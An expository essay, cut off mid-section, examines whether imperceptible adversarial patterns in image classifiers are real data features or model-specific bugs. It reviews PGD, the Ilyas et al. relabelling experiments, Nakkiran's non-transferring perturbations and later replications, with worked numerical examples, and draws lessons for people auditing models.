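# Non-robust features: real model concepts or artifacts an auditor should discount?

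## Adversarial examples, features and four questions an auditor can ask

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees the same panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had named such inputs a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and theorists still work on why they exist,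 as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The added pattern looks like coloured noise to people. Researchers disagree about why the network responds to it. Some think the pattern contains a real feature of gibbons, present in ordinary photographs but too faint for people to see, that the network has learned to detect. Others think it is an accident of one network, a shortcut tied to one training task, or a side effect of packing many features into too little space. The dispute matters to auditors because several of their tools use the same kind of search that produced the pattern. An auditor here is anyone who examines a trained model to report what it has learned and what its answers depend on.

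### How the search works

A classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers (150,528 for a colour photograph 224 pixels square) and returns a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters θ, which training adjusts to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is a number that is high when the classifier does badly on an input x whose correct label is y.

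The gradient of the loss is a list of local rates of change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes each entry as the rate at which the output changes with one input while the others stay fixed. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

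Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a gibbon, so the attacker sets a maximum size ε for the change. Size is commonly measured with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, or the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Two changes with almost the same L2 size can have very different L-infinity sizes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 150,528 numbers in an image by 0.01. The change has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9. Changing only fifteen numbers from 0 to 1 has almost the same L2 size but an L-infinity size of 1. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. For example, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but can be large in both norms.

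Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the score, the small increases add up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With weights of size 0.01 and ε of 0.01, the score for the image above rises by about 15. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 0.04, because its effects mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but many are nearly linear over short distances, where the same arithmetic applies.

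Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single step of size ε along the sign of each gradient entry. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard method, takes many smaller steps. For an L-infinity limit, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
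4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value. With ε at 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.54 returns to 0.53.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The fourth step is the "projection". The name "descent" is historical, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

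The same search can serve as a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is any change within the limit and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst version of each image that the attack can find. In practice, adversarial training alternates the two. For each batch, it runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. A small worst-case loss over every allowed change would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. PGD finds a high point of the loss but cannot certify that it is the highest, so resistance to PGD is strong evidence of robustness but not proof.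 That evidence covers only the changes that the chosen norm and ε allow. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, point out that there was never much reason to expect standard training to produce a robust network, because it minimizes average loss on unaltered data and contains no penalty for fragility.

### Three things people call a feature

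People mean different things when they call adversarial patterns "features". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels that nobody could name. The paper calls a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst small change to the input, and non-robust if it predicts the label but stops doing so after such a change.

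Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) object in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this definition is too broad to distinguish "cat" and "car" from the mixture "cat plus car", which is also a function of the input. Their own work concerns a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature in this second sense has its own direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Any direction in a layer defines a function of the input, whose value is how far the image's activations lie along that direction. Every feature in the second sense is therefore also one in the first, but many functions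 of the input have no direction in any layer.

The third sense of "feature" is a human concept, such as "striped", "polite" or "tumour". Even careful writers slip into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. A page later they use "feature" for a model representation of a human-interpretable concept. Elhage and colleagues don't require features to be intelligible, because a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure its users do not yet understand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the most minimal definition. For them a feature is a subspace of a model's representation, and whether it means anything is a separate question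 that needs separate evidence. Most of the confusion goes away if we use "feature" for the function and the direction, and "concept" only for categories that people have.

### Three tools that read meaning into a change

Feature visualization generates an image by gradient ascent, adjusting it until it strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. The analyst then infers from the image what that unit or direction responds to.

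A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs, for example to make a language model refuse more requests. If refusals increase, the experimenter may conclude that the direction represents refusal.

To make an ascent-based counterfactual, an auditor starts with a real input, such as a chest X-ray that the model labels healthy, and changes it by gradient ascent until the model labels it diseased. The auditor then uses the difference between the two images to explain what the model's label depends on.

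All three search for a change, or apply one, and interpret the effect. Counterfactuals are very similar to PGD, since a targeted attack also starts from a real input and climbs towards a chosen answer. The two differ mainly in how far the image may move, what other constraints the analyst adds, and what the analyst hopes to see. Steering vectors are less similar. Some come from an optimization, but others are the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, which involves no search. Even so, the analyst makes the same kind of inference, that the model must represent something wherever a change moved the output. That inference would also make the panda's coloured noise a picture of a gibbon. Whether it is one depends on what "real" means, and the word covers at least four questions.

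### Four questions inside the word "real"

Is the pattern predictive in the data? Does this model use it on natural, unmodified inputs? Do other models learn it? Can people understand it?

An invented example shows how the four questions can have different answers for the same feature. A classifier tells grey herons from white egrets in photographs from two nature reserves. Nearly all the herons live at one reserve, where the camera's compression leaves a faint grid in every file. The grid predicts "heron" very well in these photographs, but will stop doing so when the reserve replaces the camera. A network trained on the full-size files may come to depend on the grid, but one trained on shrunken copies cannot, because shrinking removes it. People can't see the grid by eye, but an engineer could easily explain it, so a feature can be invisible without being unintelligible. Grey plumage is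 visible, nameable and predictive, but we still don't know how much the first network uses it when the grid is available.

Whether the grid is "real" depends on which question the auditor means, and each question needs different evidence. The auditor can determine whether the grid is predictive from statistics on the photographs, without using a model. To find out whether other models learn it, the auditor tests for transfer by checking whether a perturbation or feature found on one model also works on another. If it does, the models may have learned the same pattern because it is in the data or because they share an architecture and its biases.

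The question about use is the hardest because "use" can mean either sensitivity or reliance. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. A model is sensitive to a direction if its output moves when someone pushes along it, and relies on the direction if it helps determine the output on natural inputs. Suppose the heron classifier computes the score 2p + 50q and answers "heron" when the score is positive. The variable p is the greyness of the plumage, from −1 to 1, and q is the strength of another faint pattern that never exceeds 0.001 in either direction in real photographs. An attacker who raises q to 0.05 adds 2.5 to the score, which turns every egret into a heron, so the classifier is extremely sensitive to q. On real photographs, though, q contributes at most 0.05, which can change the answer only for birds whose greyness is within 0.025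 of the midpoint. The classifier therefore relies almost entirely on p, but a tool that looks for the easiest way to change the answer will always find q.

In the contrast Engstrom and colleagues draw, the features a model relies on are ones that help to classify new inputs. It seems better to separate reliance from usefulness, because an overfitted network may depend heavily on a quirk of its training photographs that predicts nothing in other photographs, and an auditor would want to know about it.

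Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder from causal inference, which helps explain why the test for reliance is harder. The lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the top is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case had something been different. A correlation between q and the answer is an association, while sensitivity is an intervention effect. "The model called this bird a heron because of q" belongs on the top rung, since it is a claim about what the answer would have been for the same photograph without q. Testing it requires deciding whether "without q" means setting q to zero, to its average, or to its value in another photograph, and these choices can give different results. Joshi and colleagues also warn that decoding a pattern from a model's activations does not show that the model's later computations depend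 on it. For example, the grid could be decodable from a middle layer and have no effect on the answer.

### Two ways to get an audit wrong

An auditor can mistakenly dismiss a cue that the model uses. For example, the auditor might take a camera's grid pattern for noise from the visualization method and report that the classifier recognizes plumage. The classifier then fails when the camera changes. Ilyas and colleagues argue that some explanation methods build in this error by forcing their output to look natural or smooth. This can hide features that are predictive and meaningful to the model, because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive signal.

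The opposite error is to report a concept that the model does not have. Suppose an auditor finds a direction that makes a language model's answers more candid, and reports that the model represents honesty. Joshi and colleagues would call the direction only a "control handle", which may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model never uses on its own. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes a stricter standard from Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. The candour direction might well pass a loose version of the second test but fail the first, if its activation hardly varies between the honest and dishonest texts the model ordinarily processes. A developer who believes that the model has an honesty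 feature may then monitor it and wrongly take a lack of alerts as evidence that the model is being honest.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. An auditor who discounts everything humans can't interpret will seldom mistake noise for a concept, but will miss the grid. An auditor who counts every direction that changes the output as a concept will catch the grid, but will also report q.

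## The case that imperceptible patterns are real features of the data

The main evidence that patterns like the panda's coloured noise are real features comes from experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They trained new networks on photographs whose labels look wrong to any person, because only a faint adversarial perturbation connected each photograph to its label. These networks then classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. If the perturbations had been mere quirks of the network they were made to fool, the new networks should have learned nothing useful from them.

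### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues precisely define robust and non-robust features for a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. They normalize each feature f to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. The expression on the left is the feature's correlation with the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. Here an attacker picks the most damaging allowed change δ for each input.
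- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Under attack, its correlation with the label turns negative.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data in which a feature can predict the label almost perfectly and still fail after a tiny change. Each example has one strong input, which equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak inputs, say 10,000, each drawn at random with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

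The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them divides the noise by 100 and leaves the mean at 0.03, which is now three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.06 against the label, a small amount next to each input's standard deviation of 1, the mean moves to 0.03 on the wrong side of zero and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack barely affects the strong input, which stays close to +1 or −1.

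| Feature | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong input | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak input | 51.2% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is more useful than the strong input, so training that minimizes average loss will give the average a lot of weight. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every highly accurate classifier on these data is fragile. The strong input is wrong 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on 1% of inputs, so when the strong input conflicts with the weak ones, it must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of cases, except that now the weak inputs are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least four times in five, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

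Some data don't require a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate and fragile one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) similarly proves that ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly non-robust features when those features are present in many parts of an input and robust features are present in few. These proofs are about invented data and don't show whether photographs contain such features.

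### Four data sets made from photographs

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and sort them by robustness, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to do the sorting. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, but also used restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal.

They built the first data set, the robust set, in four steps.

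1. Adversarially train a network, so that it depends mostly on robust features.
2. Take a training photograph with label y and record its activations in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training photograph at random and alter it by gradient descent until its activations in that layer match the recorded ones.
4. Save the altered photograph with the label y.

The altered photograph has the features that the robust network uses for y. Its other features come from a randomly chosen photograph, so they should be unrelated to the label. A network trained on the robust set without adversarial training classified 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Under an attack with an L2 limit of 0.25, it classified 48.2% correctly, while a network trained the same way on the original photographs classified 4.5% correctly. Only the training data differed, so the data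 must be partly responsible for the fragility.

However, adversarial training on the original photographs gave 82.5% under the same attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When they repeated the extraction on the network trained on the robust set, the resulting images looked more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one, so non-robust features had returned. They propose that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, and that a data set therefore can't force a network to compute robust features in a robust way. If so, the two kinds of feature are less cleanly divided than the name "robust set" suggests.

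The second data set, the non-robust set, is made with the same four steps but uses an ordinary network instead of the robust one. Its images mostly resemble the randomly chosen starting photographs, so their labels look wrong. A network trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary test photographs and almost zero under attack. However, the procedure doesn't limit how much an image may change, so the result is weaker evidence about imperceptible patterns specifically.

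The other two data sets have such a limit, and the argument depends mostly on them. Ilyas and colleagues made them as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Take a photograph with label y and choose a target class t.
3. Run PGD on the photograph until the network classifies it as t, keeping the L2 size of the change within 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet.
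4. Save the altered photograph with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these pairs alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, moves each pixel value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. People still see the original object, so nearly all the labels look wrong to them. In the random-target set, t is a class drawn at random for each photograph, and in the fixed-target set, it is always the next class in the list. For example, "deer" comes after "cat" in CIFAR-10, so every cat photograph in the fixed-target set receives a "deer" perturbation and the label "deer".

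| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the ten classes are the same size, so guessing gives 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories that make up the nine classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% unless someone rebalanced the test photographs. The networks did not simply learn to answer "dog", since the relabelling separated dogs from that label, but their score of 64.4% is less striking than it first appears.

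Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed targets, so the results do not depend on peculiarities of one much-used test set. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rewrote the relabelling experiments independently and reproduced the effect.

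### Why the fixed-target result is stronger

PGD moves robust features a little as well as non-robust ones, and a network might learn from that movement. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A change of 0.1 can't reverse it, so it is robust. If labels are assigned at random, the feature has no correlation with them. But if an attacker shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each photograph's new label, a correlation of 0.1 appears. No stronger visible cue predicts the new labels, so a network could learn the ordinary difference between cats and dogs from this weak correlation.

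Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters. He took ten provably robust linear features from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled photographs using only those features. After training on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more.

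Goh's features come from CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for random targets. He describes his figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% matches their restricted ImageNet result. If we subtract 10 points for guessing from both 23.5% and 63.3%, leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the random-target result. A control by Ilyas and colleagues points to a similar amount. When they generated the random-target perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which has few non-robust features to flip, the new network reached 25.2%.

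In the fixed-target set, leakage lowers test accuracy. Every cat photograph has the label "deer", so its cat-like features are strongly associated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation towards "deer" can't undo that. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. Goh's ten robust features scored 6.81% here, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from features that the perturbations changed enough to reverse, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

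Ilyas and colleagues also measured which cue the new network had learned. They scored it on the test photographs a second time, counting "deer" as the correct answer for a cat and so on through the list. It scored only 16.2% by this rule, against 43.7% with the true labels, so it leaned more on the imperceptible cue when both cues predicted the training labels. The pattern reversed after training on a fixed-target set made with a robust network, with scores of 65.5% by the shifted rule and 5.8% with the true labels. The preference for the imperceptible cue may not carry over to natural photographs, because PGD can make a fragile pattern stronger than it would ordinarily be.

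The fixed-target set also helps with a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε times a measure of its fragility. A feature can therefore meet the definition in two very different ways. It can combine many weak, fragile signals into a strong one, like the average of the 10,000 inputs, or it can mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one (contamination).

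Suppose f = 0.6r + 0.8u. The feature r has a usefulness of 0.9 and the attacker cannot move it, while u is unrelated to the label and the attacker can move it by 3. The usefulness of f is 0.54 on ordinary inputs and falls by 2.4 under attack, to −1.86. So f meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part, u, doesn't help predict the label. If the features in photographs were like f, an attack would change only u, and r would still match the original class. A network trained on the fixed-target set would then learn to associate r with the wrong label and fail the test. The network didn't fail, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Goh adds that nobody has a definition that separates features like f from those whose fragile part is predictive, so for now they can be distinguished by the experiment but not by the theory's definitions.

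### Is the second network copying the first?

A different objection concerns where the labels come from. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then took the 18,768 of the 50,000 training photographs that the network misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs, with no perturbations added, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

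He then trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, and had it classify the clothes in FashionMNIST, a similar collection. It might label a dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothes with these digit labels recognized 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace argues that all these results are forms of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its answers. Even a wrong answer carries information about the network that gave it. On this view, the relabelling experiments show that networks can learn from each other's mistakes, and adversarial perturbations are only one way to produce them.

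Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this but dispute that it counts against them. The experiments work when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's parameters. The first network must be passing on features, and these improve the second one's accuracy on new photographs only if they predict the photographs' labels. They also note that a linear classifier can be recovered completely from enough labelled points, but a deep network is far too flexible for that. Their best counterexample is a set of perturbations from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which fool the first network but from which a second one learns nothing useful. If matching the first network's answers were enough to make the second one accurate, these perturbations would have worked too.

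The reply seems right about whether the patterns are predictive. Wallace's mislabelled photographs can contain visible reasons for the error, such as a horse on the green background typical of frog photographs. Such cues can't explain the fixed-target result, where everything visible favours the wrong label. Wallace also gives a toy example in which distillation passes on meaningless information. A small network memorizes random labels for 32 points, and a second network trained on its adversarial examples recovers 23 of those labels. But Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks had to classify photographs that neither had trained on, where memorizing random labels would not help.

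His objection does limit the conclusion in another way, because the second network is trained on the fragile patterns only after the first has selected and probably amplified them. We therefore can't infer from the second network's accuracy how readily a network would learn these patterns from natural photographs, or how heavily the first network depends on them.

### Transfer and the two ways of measuring distance

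If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn similar features, and an attack on one network should often fool another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They also trained the same architectures on the original photographs and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them.

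The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set. This held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's perturbations to the plot, and they fell on the same trend line. Models learn little from these perturbations, and they transfer poorly. Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation would also appear if some of them had biases similar to the ResNet-50's.

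Ilyas and colleagues also explain mathematically why a change that looks tiny to us can have a large effect on a classifier's output. They assume that inputs from the two classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ for an input x. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to directions in which inputs vary little, because even a short move in such a direction is unusual.

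Consider an invented example with two coordinates. The first has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative, but the first gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 40. For a typical positive input, each contributes 4 to the score, for a total of 8. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.2 can lower the score by only 0.4 along the first coordinate but by 8 along the second, which reduces the score to zero.

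The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's limit is set in raw units. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the added loss from an attack depends on the mismatch between these two measures. For a fixed total variance, this added loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree up to scale.

Adversarial training reduces the mismatch by changing the classifier's measure. It learns the same means but replaces Σ with

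Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and 1/λ grows with the size of attack that the training allows for. With 1/λ at 0.1, the weight on the second coordinate in the example falls from 40 to about 0.85, while the weight on the first falls only from 2 to about 1.7. The second coordinate is as informative as before, but the classifier now largely ignores it. On this account, adversarial training imposes a human choice about which changes count as small and gives up some real information to do so.

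### Replications from 2026 and a rival explanation

The networks in these experiments are dated, but the central result still holds. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and got 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets. The fixed-target result is ten points lower than the original but more than three times the rate expected from guessing.

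*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the random-target experiment to five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images did better than guessing on all five. Their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment did not use fixed targets, so leakage of the kind Goh found could have contributed to these results.

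Their other results show how closely these features are tied to the conditions in which the images were made. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, first on normal test images and then on images they had altered with blur, noise, compression and the like.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, altered | 24.89% | 45.78% |
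| Retinal scans, normal | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, altered | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on normal images but raised it by much more on altered ones. Only the pneumonia images showed no such gain. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' drop in accuracy on altered images to non-robust features, and the networks trained on those features alone also mostly fell to just above chance. A fragile pattern can therefore be real in images from one scanner and disappear in images from another, like the compression grid in the heron photographs. However, the alterations were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other hospitals.

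Both replications used convolutional networks. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results from vision transformers, the architecture behind many newer image models, but have not tested them. Newer models are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a vision-transformer version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. But they explain its vulnerability by geometry, without appealing to predictive features.

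Researchers used gradient ascent to turn random noise into images that a model confidently assigns to a class, and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. Natural photographs of one kind of scene vary in about 20 directions. The images that CLIP matched to a phrase like "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Among 18 other networks, those with smaller regions were harder to attack.

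This explains why small perturbations exist, but not why training on them teaches a second network to classify ordinary photographs. Both explanations could be true, since a network that responds to many faint features would also have class regions that extend in many directions. However, one result counts against treating every successful search as the discovery of a feature. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search with a string of random letters in place of a phrase and found images that matched the nonsense just as strongly, in a region of about the same dimension.

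### How much the evidence settles

In Engstrom and colleagues' modest summary, the 2019 paper claims that adversarial vulnerability "can arise from flipping features in the data" that help classify ordinary inputs. Removing a network's bugs will therefore not be enough to make it robust. They explicitly do not claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs. They also do not claim that the data are solely responsible, since some architectures may be able to learn a predictive pattern that others cannot.

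Many of the smallest adversarial perturbations exploit bugs of a single network, rather than features of the data. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network and checked whether each successful perturbation also affected four others, identical except for their random starting parameters. When each number in the input could change by at most 3/255, 32.3% of the perturbations had almost no effect on the other four networks. At 8/255, only 0.1% did. The test may undercount bugs, because it would also count a quirk shared by all five networks as a feature of the data. These results contradict a stronger view, common among people who study networks' internal workings, that experiments have shown adversarial examples simply are features. The best argument for that view is that perturbations from which networks learn nothing, like Nakkiran's, appear only when someone designs the search to produce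 them, but Crawford and colleagues found that this is true only of large perturbations.

The relabelling experiments most clearly answer the first of the four questions an auditor can ask. They show that some imperceptible patterns are predictive in the data, at least when new images resemble the training images. An auditor therefore has no reason to dismiss a pattern just because it is faint or looks like noise.

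It is less certain whether a given model uses such patterns on natural inputs. The attack shows that the first network is sensitive to them, and the second network's test score shows that they are informative at their natural strength, but neither measures how much the first network relies on them when visible features are also available. The best evidence of that reliance is indirect. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. In experiments by Mouton and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on normal medical images by 2 to 12 points. These losses suggest that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features. But adversarial training also changes networks in other ways, and comparing two networks can't show which features decided one network's answer to one photograph.

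The experiments provide little evidence about whether people could understand the patterns, since Ilyas and colleagues identified them by their effects and did not try to describe them. The evidence that other models learn them is encouraging but narrow. The patterns transferred between different architectures, but every network in the relabelling experiments was an image classifier, and each pair learned to sort the same classes.

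## The case that they belong to one model or one training task

A perturbation can fool one network almost every time and leave a second unaffected, even when both have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. Nakkiran constructed such perturbations by changing the objective of the search used to find them. They are hard to explain as features of the data, since the second network trained on the same data and did not learn them. Other researchers argue that even patterns that transfer between classifiers may be specific to a single training method.

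### A search that spares other networks

Nakkiran suspected that PGD mixes changes that add real features of the target class with changes that matter only to the attacked network. If an attacker wants a network to call a dog a plane, the gradient probably makes the photograph slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue sky. Blueness is a real feature of plane photographs, so a second network trained on the altered photographs might learn from the blue alone, even if they also contain changes that matter only to the first network.

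To isolate the component that matters to one network, he trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀. All were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. He then looked for an altered photograph x′, within the size limit, that minimizes

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where t is the target class and y is the true one. The first term is small when f gives the wrong answer t, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the right answer. Making the dog bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, because the other networks also associate blue with planes. The search therefore favours changes that only f responds to.

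Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the search had not used. An attack counted as transferring if the new network also output t.

| Limit on the change | Search | Fooled the target network | Fooled the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

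The new network had the same architecture and was trained on the same photographs with the same procedure, so his perturbations must depend on details of f's parameters that a second training run does not reproduce.

He then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment and scored each new network on ordinary test photographs against both the true labels and labels shifted by one class.

| Limit on the change | Search | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
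|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new networks learned from the visible object rather than the perturbation, so they classified most cats as deer. Their scores of 2.5% and 2.8% are below the 10% expected from guessing, and the search may be partly responsible. Its second term favors changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the true class, so the search may add faint cat features to a cat labeled "deer".

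A random-target version avoids this difficulty, because the visible object is then unrelated to the label. Crawford and colleagues ran this version with Nakkiran's search and got 11.3% accuracy, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The perturbations from Nakkiran's search seem to contain almost nothing that helps classify ordinary photographs.

The PGD results also bear on a reply from Engstrom and colleagues, the original authors, who argue that if PGD merely leaked a few real features into an otherwise meaningless perturbation, a new network would rely mostly on the visible object. Their own networks relied more on the faint cue. In Nakkiran's L-infinity experiment, however, the visible object had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%, even with ordinary PGD. Which cue a network relies on more evidently depends on how the attacker limits and runs the search.

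### Fragile networks from robust data

The data in Nakkiran's second example contain no fragile features. The task is to tell white squares from black ones. Pixels are +1 in white squares and −1 in black squares, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong.

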